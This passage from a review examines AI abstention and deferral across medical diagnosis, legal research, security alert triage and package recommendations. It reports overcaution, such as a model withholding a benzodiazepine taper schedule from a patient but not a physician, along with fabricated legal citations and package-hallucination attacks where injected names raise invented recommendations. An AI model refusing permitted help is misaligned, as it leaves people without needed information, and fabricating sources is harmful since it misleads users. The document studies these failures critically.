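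| Result in the two-way test | Situations | What changed with three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 14 became a right diagnosis or a deferral |
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 43 were no longer right diagnoses |
| Abstained | 63 | 15 became right diagnoses |

The last row shows a result that the two-way test leaves out. Of the 63 abstentions, 15 concerned patients whom the model could diagnose correctly under the other arrangement. Right diagnoses fell from 105 to 78, while wrong ones fell only from 32 to 30. The published totals imply that only one of the 14 rescued errors became a right diagnosis and 13 became deferrals. At least 12 of the 30 wrong diagnoses were new.

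If deferring carries no penalty, three choices are better by those totals only when the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is more than 13.5 times the reward for a right one. Part of the loss probably came from Qwen requesting facts when none remained. The test recorded these requests as unanswered and stopped there, whereas a working system could tell the model that it had all the facts and let it choose again.

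Qwen was not clearly good at choosing its questions either. It gave a diagnosis in 67.6% of 105 situations after an answer to its own question, compared with 57.1% after an answer to a question picked at random. It was right in 43.8% of all situations with its own question and 38.1% with a random one, a difference small enough to be chance. Its chosen question may have made it more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable.

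The study has no record of what a clinician would have done, so it cannot show which requests or deferrals were appropriate. It ran the two-way test only on Qwen, and it ran the GPT model with reasoning turned off. The list of questions also made asking easier than in a real conversation, where the model has to produce the question itself.

In an emergency, each minute spent waiting to give a diagnosis can harm the patient. *DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) trained a small model to follow a conversation between an ambulance crew and a patient and decide repeatedly whether to name a diagnosis or wait. Training penalized a wrong first diagnosis more than never giving one, but also penalized delay and changing away from a correct diagnosis. The model's first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time on 60 transcribed emergency simulations and 51.2% of the time on recorded medical history-taking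 exams. A test that offers only one chance to answer or abstain would not measure timing, which matters because waiting may be right in the first minute but wrong by the tenth.

### Harm by omission

IatroBench tests for the opposite failure, in which a model withholds useful information it could give. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios in which good medical advice might conflict with a model's safety training. Six models answered each scenario ten times, giving 3,600 replies. The benchmark scores replies from 0 to 3 for harm by commission (dangerous statements) and from 0 to 4 for harm by omission (missing help).

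In one scenario, a patient who has taken alprazolam (Xanax) three times a day for three years has ten days of pills left. Their psychiatrist has retired, their doctor will not prescribe it, and the next appointment is six weeks away. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule for reducing the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give one in all five replies that Gringras audited. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, it gave a schedule all five times.

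Withholding the schedule resembles a policy refusal more than abstention, because the model could produce it. The effect on a patient with nowhere else to turn is much the same. The replies did contain other help, including a warning against stopping suddenly, signs that required emergency care, and several ways to get a temporary prescription. The schedule was also not clearly safe. All five replies to the psychiatrist included a caution that ten days was too short or lacked evidence, and no guideline validates the ten-day schedule in IatroBench's own reference answer.

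Across 22 pairs of scenarios, five models had an average omission score of 1.38 when the patient asked and 1.00 when a doctor asked. The difference came mainly from advice likely to trigger a model's caution. In eight closely audited pairs, the models covered 68.9% of this advice for patients and 82.0% for doctors. They covered the other points on the physician's checklist at similar rates, 71.2% for patients and 72.9% for doctors. A general preference for doctors is therefore a less likely explanation, although eight pairs is a small sample.

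A model can also look safe on one score but not on the other. GPT-5.2 had the lowest commission score, 0.09, but an omission score of 1.13. Eighteen of its replies were blank, and without them its omission score falls to 0.64. A test that counted only dangerous statements would have treated these blank replies as harmless. Most of them reached the limit on output length, so they may reflect a technical failure instead of caution.

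### Did the judge miss real omissions?

Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 to audit 785 replies against the checklists and Gemini 3 Flash to score replies with a simpler set of rules. Of the 551 replies in which the audit found some harm by omission, Gemini gave 477 (86.6%) a score of zero.

Two physicians, one of them Gringras, scored 100 replies using the judge's rules and agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the judge did not miss omissions that physicians could see when applying the same rules. Under those rules, a reply that offers at least one workable way forward can score no higher than 1 for omission, and a reply that declines to give a schedule but suggests an emergency department usually qualifies. Both physicians and Gemini scored a reply from Opus that withheld the alprazolam schedule as zero.

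The disagreement is therefore mainly about what counts as an omission. The audit deducts points for missing checklist items, while the judge's rules depend on whether the patient has somewhere to go. The judge's standard seems reasonable for someone who can reach an emergency department, but it hides the harm to someone who has already tried every route. Physicians scoring the same replies with the audit's checklist would provide the missing comparison.

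The choice of scorer also changes which models appear to withhold from patients. The gap between patients and doctors for Opus's replies was 0.65 points when Opus scored them, but 0.06 when Gemini did. Under Gemini's scoring, Llama 4 had a gap of 0.83, though it did poorly with both groups. The average gap under Gemini was 0.22, so some difference remains without Opus as the scorer, but the evidence that Opus withholds from patients is weak.

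The study's design also limits what can be concluded from these scores. Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered caution in at least four models during pilot tests, so the scores cannot show how often models withhold advice in ordinary use. The paired questions differed in wording and clinical detail as well as in who asked, and the reference answers differed within 14 of the 22 pairs. Most of the audited replies came from a pilot run, contrary to the preregistered plan. Gringras also predicted that models with more safety training would have larger gaps, but the results did not support this.

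Omissions can also come from poor medical performance. In a scenario about distinguishing panic from a heart problem, the models covered only 22% of the checklist when a doctor asked, although this figure is based on six replies. Gringras cites *First, do NOHARM* (2025), in which 76.6% of the clinical errors that 31 models made on real specialist cases were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test. If a model leaves out a heart test because it lacks medical knowledge, loosening its safety rules would not help.

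### Too little abstention or too much?

Models answer too readily when a medical question lacks a key fact or a correct option. Several studies found this, including one with recent models, though exam instructions that call for a best answer make the problem look worse. The evidence that models also withhold too much from patients is weaker. It comes mainly from scenarios chosen to provoke caution, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the scorer.

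False reassurance and needless alarm can also occur in the same product. The best models in MedSafe-Dx missed about 2% of serious cases and flagged more than a quarter of harmless ones. By contrast, a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), which Gringras cites, found 52% under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than the case needed. A general instruction to be more cautious could reduce under-triage, or it could make a model withhold advice to go to hospital.

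These results would fit models that respond more to how risky a topic sounds than to whether they have enough information, but no study here tests that directly. A researcher could test it by giving the same models routine and alarming questions, each with and without a key fact. Models that abstain for the right reason would do so mainly when the fact was missing, whether the question was routine or alarming.

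## Abstention in legal and security advice

A lawyer can check a chatbot's answer before filing anything in court. Someone without a lawyer may be unable to check it, and may have nobody else to ask if the chatbot declines to answer. The chatbot therefore needs different confidence thresholds for answering these two users, sometimes even when they ask the same question.

### What errors and silence cost in law

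The most visible legal errors are citations of court cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. The database held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In 933 of the 2,203 cases listed in October, a filing cited a real source for a claim that the source does not support (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*).

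The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, but late additions to the database may explain part of the fall. Subtracting the 1,390 cases from 2026 leaves 944 from earlier years, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of 2025. More than 200 older decisions were evidently added later, and the same may happen with recent ones.

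The penalties vary widely. In entries from April and May 2026, Alabama's supreme court ordered a lawyer to pay $17,200, and Georgia's suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. People without lawyers mostly received warnings, but an Iowa appeals court treated one such person's arguments as waived because no valid authority supported them. A wrong deadline can do even more harm, since someone who responds late may lose without a hearing.

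Abstention also harms people without lawyers. They account for most of the cases in the database, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites estimates that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. An older figure is that 98% of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer.

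With L as the error penalty and C as the deferral cost, the threshold is (L − C)/(1 + L), as explained earlier. These invented costs show how much it can vary:

| Question | L | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer asks for a case that supports an argument | 19 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| A tenant without a lawyer asks for a case to cite | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The same tenant asks how long they have to answer an eviction claim | 9 | 6 | 0.30 |

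The deadline question has a low threshold for answering because a tenant who gets no answer may miss the deadline anyway. If the model can't determine whether the tenant has five days or ten, it can also state the uncertainty and advise replying within five, which is safer than guessing because it meets either deadline.

People without lawyers also tend to ask questions that are harder to answer correctly. Lou and Shin cite a survey of US federal courts in which self-represented people's filings often left out important facts or buried them in a long story. In another study they cite, models given incomplete prompts filled in the missing facts and answered 41.1% of the time. Every legal benchmark Lou and Shin know of uses questions that a lawyer has already put in order, so the results probably overstate how often a model would be right for a tenant.

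### The Stanford test of legal research tools

In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 preregistered questions to three commercial tools that look up legal documents before answering, and graded every answer by hand (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported it, and as false if it contained a factual error or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete.

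Treating incomplete answers as abstentions gives each tool's coverage and selective risk. The last two columns apply the payoff rule with free abstention.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | False | Coverage | Selective risk | Payoff per 100 questions, L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 82% | 21% | 48 | 14 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 75% | 44% | 9 | −57 |
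| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 38% | 45% | 3 | −31 |

Ask Practical Law AI gave false answers to about as many questions as Lexis+ AI, but only because it answered far fewer. Nearly half of its answers were false, about the same share as for Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's tool has a higher payoff than Ask Practical Law AI when the penalty L is below about 1.4, and a lower payoff above that. Lexis+ AI has the highest payoff of the tools at every penalty in the table, but a user would do better to ignore it once L exceeds 3.8.

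The test recorded no confidence scores, so each tool can be plotted only as a single point instead of a risk-coverage curve. Counting correct answers without sources as abstentions makes coverage lower and selective risk higher than under the usual definitions. Ask Practical Law AI could search only its publisher's own practice guides, so its low coverage may reflect missing documents more than caution. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

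Many of the errors were hard to spot. Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules stating that certain deadlines are jurisdictional, meaning a court cannot excuse missing them. Someone who believed this might abandon a claim that a court would still hear. The tool also repeated points from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect it was designed to hide such citations. Withholding the source but keeping the claim is worse than abstaining, because the reader loses the easiest way to discover the mistake.

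### Newer legal tests

Commercial tools did poorly again in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tested the features that Westlaw and Lexis sell for comparing state laws. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states, Westlaw's was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. When Lexis left a state out of its list, the researchers counted this as "no", as a user probably would. Lexis found only 29% of the provisions in the answer key. Its list doesn't show whether an omitted state has no such law or the search missed it, so a user can mistake a failed search for a "no".

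Demir's test, from October 2026, measured abstention directly. Each of its 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, and asked which of five holdings (the point a court decided) the cited case stood for. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so that the right choice was "none of these". Six of the ten models tested were ordinary language models. The other four were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These are five of the ten:

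| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 81.1% | 2.6% |

The table, in which Jev looks the most cautious, omits wrong picks on questions that did have a right answer. The published accuracy figures imply that Jev made these on 12.6% of such questions and Gemini on 10.0%. Over the whole test, Jev therefore gave a wrong holding only slightly less often than Gemini (18.1% against 18.7%), and it abstained needlessly far more often. Jev would have given more wrong holdings than Gemini if fewer than about a quarter of the questions had lacked a right answer.

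Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, and needless referrals to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is about 1.1 more needless referrals for each wrong citation avoided, which is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless referral. The scoring leaves out the work of reviewing referred questions that have no right answer.

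Training a model on a subject can make it worse at abstaining. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested models on Korean fire-safety rules, where one regulation often relies on another for a definition. When the researchers withheld the second regulation, the models should have replied that the question could not be answered, but those adapted to the subject were more likely than others to make up an answer.

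Newer models don't always invent fewer citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. The share of citations that matched no real case, or gave the wrong name for one, fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. It then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The researchers also had GPT-5 check citations using a legal database. It found 84.4% of the errors they had planted, but its F1 score of 55% implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

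There is less evidence on abstention in law than in medicine. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found few peer-reviewed tests of legal AI, each covering particular tools on a particular task at one point in time. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless lookup. For MedSafe-Dx, a comparable ratio could be derived from triage research. None of the legal tests measures what happens to a person who gets no answer.

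### When the right answer depends on the court

All these scores require someone to decide which answers are correct. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a source supports a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the type of court and the stage of the case. The same statement can be right in Ohio but wrong in Texas, or become wrong when the law changes. If the user hasn't named a state, the model should ask which one applies. If it gives the most common rule instead, it will be wrong for users in states with a different rule.

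Courts in the same jurisdiction sometimes disagree on a legal question. Until a higher court settles it, neither "yes" nor "no" is correct, and the best reply explains the disagreement. An evaluator can grade whether the reply describes both positions accurately, or treat the model's confidence as a forecast of how a court will rule. The forecast can be scored only if a court eventually decides the question.

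A model can also hedge by claiming that courts disagree. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. As the defender recalls, the tool might reply that the state's courts are split and cite a case that doesn't support that claim. A grader who gave credit for caution without reading the case would miss the error.

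Experts disagree about grades and make mistakes in answer keys. Another grader re-marked 48 answers from the Stanford test and agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the time, which is too low to confirm that a tool meets a threshold of 0.95. Afane and colleagues took their answer key from a survey by US Labor Department lawyers and found that the survey had missed provisions in several states. Correcting the key raised the measured accuracy of STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to develop, from 83% to 92%. They checked only STARA's apparent errors, so the commercial tools' scores may also be too low.

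### Closing a security alert unseen

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate, and most are harmless. A model that sorts them can close an alert or defer by sending it to an analyst. *CORTEX* (2025) describes systems that already close harmless alerts automatically.

Suppose an analyst's check costs $20 and a missed intrusion costs $500,000. If q is the probability that an alert comes from an attack, closing the alert without a check costs 500,000q dollars on average. This is less than $20 only when q is below 0.004%, or one in 25,000. The model must therefore refer the alert to an analyst unless it puts the probability that the alert is harmless above 99.996%.

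By the 3/n rule, confirming such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 75,000 closed alerts with no missed attacks. Somebody has to check all of them, which costs $1.5 million at $20 each. A single miss raises the number needed to about 119,000.

Even that might prove little. If nobody attacked the company while the evaluators collected the alerts, a program that closed everything would pass. One intrusion can also set off dozens of related alerts, so the results are not independent, as the rule requires. A more practical test is to replay known attacks, measure what share of their alerts the model closes, and multiply by an estimate of how common attack alerts are. With the costs above, the model can afford to miss the following shares on average:

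| Share of alerts that come from attacks | Largest share of them the model can miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4% |

The calculation treats every missed alert as a missed intrusion, which is too strict if another alert from the same attack reaches an analyst.

### What rare events do to the measures

Suppose one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, and a program closes every alert with a confidence of 0.9999. It misses every attack, but it is right 99.99% of the time and has an ECE of zero. Its AURC, with ties in random order, is 0.0001. A perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.000000005, but both round to zero at three decimal places.

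Calibration errors too small to notice can also reverse the decision. If a model is 99.997% sure that certain alerts are harmless, the expected cost of closing them seems to be $15 each, less than the $20 for a check. If the true figure is 99.99%, the expected cost is $50 each. The ECE for these alerts is only 0.00007, and in a sample of 100,000 the expected number of attacks is ten instead of three. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999 when they compute BAS, which is below the 0.99996 threshold for closing an alert unchecked, so their version of BAS can't test this decision.

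AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, so it would show that the program that closes every alert performs poorly. But with only ten attacks in the sample, one badly ranked attack can change AUROC by up to 0.1. The share of attacks missed and the share of alerts sent to analysts are easier to interpret, as long as the evaluator reports both.

### Tests of alert triage

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network and had models investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack. The models could search the surrounding records before closing an alert or escalating it. They tested five common ways of organizing the work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

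Many misses followed searches that found nothing. One approach closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may mean only that the model searched in the wrong place, so the model should look further or defer. Having the model review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. In one approach, the review corrected 16 decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong.

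Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system closes an alert only with positive evidence that the activity is harmless or after a sufficiently complete investigation. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five approaches. By the table above, a miss rate of 3.1% would be low enough if one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, but not if one in 100 did.

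The test may have been too easy to support that conclusion. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two web-server rules that no harmless alert in the sample had triggered. A program that forwarded only those two kinds of alert would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. AIDA missed seven and, judging by the published figures, forwarded about 12 harmless ones. The results also come from a single attack, mostly scanning, so they are weak evidence about quieter intrusions.

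Real alerts are harder to label than staged ones. *REFINE* (2026) points out that triage criteria change over time and cites interviews in which security managers and analysts disagreed with each other. A threshold set on last year's decisions may therefore reproduce a policy the team has since dropped.

Similar arithmetic applies to reports of software flaws. Suppose checking a report takes $200 of an engineer's time, and ignoring a genuine flaw costs $50,000. Closing a report unread saves money on average only if the chance that it is genuine is below 0.4%, and confirming a rate that low takes about 750 closed reports with no genuine flaw among them. The model can often ask the reporter for a missing fact, such as the software version. Like an empty search, a failed attempt to reproduce the flaw does not prove that there is none, because the test may have used the wrong version or settings.

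### Invented software packages

Programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register an invented name, fill the package with malicious code and wait for someone to install it.

In 2025, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 576,000 code samples. At least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, and 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models. *PackMonitor* (2026) states that the study tested 16 models. The same invented names often recurred, which helps an attacker predict them.

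*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study with five leading models from 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024, and open-weight models were no longer worse. The five models had 104 invented names in common. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and one of those packages contained malicious software. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which examined code from real conversations, found that newer models invented fewer names, most of which appeared only once.

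The checking method can inflate the measured rate of invented packages. Djire and colleagues found that earlier tests had counted Python's built-in modules as inventions because they are not in the public registry, which raised the rate by up to 9.4 percentage points.

A model can also bring its rate of invented package names to zero by recommending nothing, so Djire and colleagues add a measure of usefulness, on which an empty reply scores 0. But a reply containing only invented names also scores 0, so this measure doesn't reward abstaining over inventing. An evaluator needs both measures, or a single score that ranks abstaining below recommending a useful package and above recommending an invented one.

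A program can easily check whether a package name is in the registry, which is more reliable than asking the model how sure it is. But a package that exists may still be unsafe. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small models made up already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages. A system that abstained only when a name was missing from the registry would still have recommended these packages.

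### When an adversary chooses the input

The guarantees described earlier assume that future inputs resemble past ones, but an attacker has good reason to make them different. Suppose a model has wrongly closed only one alert in 100,000. That rate is correct as an average over past alerts, but an attacker who finds one kind of activity that the model confidently treats as harmless can use it every time, and the model's error rate for that attacker will be close to 100%.

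Raising the threshold doesn't help if the model is nearly certain about these inputs, and neither does recalibrating on past data that contains few or no examples of them. Attackers can often influence what a model reads, since anyone can submit a vulnerability report or publish a package, and logs record requests sent by outsiders. Djire and colleagues tested a simple case by putting made-up package names into the prompts of eight models, all of them small. The rate of invented packages rose by up to 45 percentage points.

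Analysts can check a random sample of closed alerts, a defense that does not depend on the model's confidence. Checking 1% of them adds $0.20 to the average cost of a closed alert. If an intrusion produces 100 alerts and the model closes them all, the chance that an analyst sees at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the intrusion produces only five alerts, the chance is 5%, so some kinds of alert may need to go to an analyst however confident the model is.

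## What happens after the model hands over

The rules so far give every abstention a fixed payoff, either 0 or −C. But when a model defers, a person answers the question and can also be wrong.

Suppose the person is right with probability h, their errors cost the same L as the model's, and their time costs c points. Handing over then earns h − L(1 − h) − c on average, and answering earns p − L(1 − p). Answering is at least as good when

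p(1 + L) − L ≥ h(1 + L) − L − c, or

p ≥ h − c/(1 + L).

A harsher penalty L applies to the person's mistakes as well as the model's, so most of its effect cancels out. As L grows, the threshold rises toward h but never passes it.

Two hypothetical reviewers show the effect. One is a skilled pharmacist with time to spare. The other has a long queue, so they answer more hastily and users wait longer.

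| Who takes over | h | c | Threshold at L = 9 | Threshold at L = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (abstaining is free) | | | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Skilled pharmacist | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.978 |
| Overloaded pharmacist | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.845 |

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right and L = 9. On average, answering scores 0 points, handing over to the skilled pharmacist scores 0.6, and handing over to the overloaded one scores −1. Raising L from 9 to 99 cuts the tolerable error rate from 10% to 1% when abstaining scores 0, but only from 20% to 15.5% when the model hands over to the overloaded pharmacist.

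The rule compares only these two options, and both can be bad. At L = 99 even the skilled pharmacist loses 1.2 points on average, so a user who can safely wait would do better with no answer. A pharmacist who sometimes says "I don't know" would score higher than these figures.

Singh and colleagues calculate the cost of deferral the same way, as the cost of the review plus the reviewer's error rate times the cost of an error. However, h is hard to find because it has to be the person's accuracy, after the handover, on the questions the model hands over. Their accuracy on ordinary questions may be much higher.

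### Telling people that a model deferred

An early experiment shows how large that gap can be. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of such images. The researchers showed 198 paid participants 80 images on which a model had deferred. Without any message about the model, the participants were right 58.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the participants were not the original volunteers and the researchers had chosen images so that the model was right on exactly half. But people and the model did tend to fail on the same images.

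Telling participants that the model had deferred raised their accuracy to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people inferred the image was difficult and concentrated harder. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall. On images the model had misclassified, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than chance. The researchers did not expect these particular effects to hold for other tasks or for experts.

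### Clinicians and withheld predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested the idea on 259 clinicians in nine US states, mostly physicians and otherwise physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each clinician saw nine cases from a set of 45 real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. For each case, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease) were each contributing, and chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

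All the clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 of them saw all of an AI model's predictions, while the remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones. The researchers picked out 28 of the model's 135 predictions by hand as unreliable, and only about 10% of those 28 were right. The table covers those 28.

| Result | No AI | All predictions shown | Unreliable predictions withheld |
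|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, when it was absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments, when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly higher diagnostic accuracies of 66%, 56% and 64%.)

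Withholding the wrong predictions removed the extra false diagnoses and needless treatments they had caused, but it did not reduce missed diagnoses or treatments. When the model deferred, clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments, about as many as when it showed them wrong predictions and a third more than when they worked without AI. The increase over working without AI was statistically significant for missed treatments but not for missed diagnoses, which rose from 39% to 46%. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may account for part of either increase.

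How much this matters depends on how bad each error is compared with the other. Suppose half the patients need a given treatment. If both errors count equally, the table implies 36 errors per 100 decisions without AI, 48 with all predictions shown and 42 with the bad ones withheld. If a needless treatment counts as one point and a missed one as seven, the ratio used for triage earlier, the totals are about 129, 171 and 168 points. Withholding the bad predictions is then barely better than showing them, even though they are nearly always wrong.

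Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to pass a check confirming that it did not mean this. The conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. Or the deferral message may have made cases seem harder (difficulty ratings rose from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale) and pushed clinicians into slower, more analytic thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

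That last suggestion is nearly the opposite of Bondi and colleagues' account, in which the same impression of difficulty helped. The difference between the tasks could matter, since the wildlife participants saw either a whole prediction or none, while the clinicians saw predictions for some conditions but not others. Jabbour and colleagues also had no group whose predictions were hidden without a message, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the message from that of partial information.

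Prior experience with AI seemed to affect treatment. Missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the model deferred among the 181 clinicians who had not used AI in practice, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Missed diagnoses rose in both groups, by 8 and 5 points respectively, and the study was too small to test such differences. The clinicians who had used AI were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with AI may not be the cause.

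### Lay users who get no answer

A member of the public often has no reviewer, in which case h depends on where they turn next. In *Learning from AVA*, a 2026 study of an assistant for policy and development research, some users found "I don't know" useful in itself, while one said that repeated abstentions would send them to Google.

Abstaining can also change how people treat later answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For about half of them, the adviser replied "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions out of the middle four. The researchers counted how often people changed their answer to follow advice on the last two decisions. Among the 30% who rated their financial skill highest, acceptance was 53.3% if the adviser had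 sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it never had. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise to relief from the effort of weighing every recommendation. The self-rated experts did report less effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the rise. All the advice in the study was sound, so following it more often did no harm. With a less reliable adviser, the same effect could lead confident users to accept more mistakes.

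People may also become less willing to abstain. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, wrote questions that an AI answered incorrectly. Just having access to its advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgment. Participants with access answered correctly about a third as often as those without it, and were nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalizing errors restored only some of their caution. A reviewer who takes a deferred question to a second chatbot that always answers could be similarly affected.

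### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold hands over questions on which the model's confidence is low, even if the reviewer is no more likely to answer them correctly. Learning to defer trains the system to estimate how likely the model and the reviewer each are to be right. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right on one question and the reviewer 60%, while on another the model has a 90% chance and the reviewer 99%. If the reviewer's time costs nothing, the system should keep the first question and hand over the second. An 80% confidence threshold would do the opposite.

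*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a standard way to train such a system. The model divides a total share of 1 among the answers and an extra option, "defer". For each training question, the loss is −ln of the share on the right answer, plus −ln of the share on "defer" if the person got that question right. Over many similar questions, the loss is lowest when each answer's share is proportional to how often that answer is right, and the share on "defer" is proportional, by the same factor, to how often the person is right. "Defer" therefore gets the largest share when h exceeds the model's best p, which is the rule above with c = 0.

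*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty, c, for consulting each expert. A right answer scores 1 + L points more than a wrong one, so the penalty is c/(1 + L) as a fraction of that difference. Including this term gives the full rule. The system also chooses what extra information to acquire for the expert it consults, because a document that corrects one expert's mistake may not help another.

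This training requires the person's answers as well as the correct ones. Old records can supply the person's answers, but they show how people did before a model was choosing their cases. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that relying on such records can overstate h. Once the system is running, it gets data on the person's accuracy only from the questions it defers, and only if someone later checks the answers. If it stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it gets no data that would show when the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to collect that data.

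### How deferral changes the reviewer

The choice of which cases to defer can affect accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. Collapsed lungs would therefore make up a much larger share of a reviewer's cases than of the full set.

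The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images, which a model had deferred, as smooth or non-smooth. People who received mostly one type, whether smooth or non-smooth, were less accurate on that type than people given a balanced set. These people may have expected a more even mix and doubted a long run of identical answers, as students do in multiple-choice exams. Classifying the galaxies required no expertise, so the effect may be weaker in radiologists.

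The reviewer's workload also matters. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) account for workload when deciding which cases to defer. Their simulated reviewer's performance first improves and then declines as handovers accumulate. The system learns which cases to hand over while keeping the total between a set minimum and maximum.

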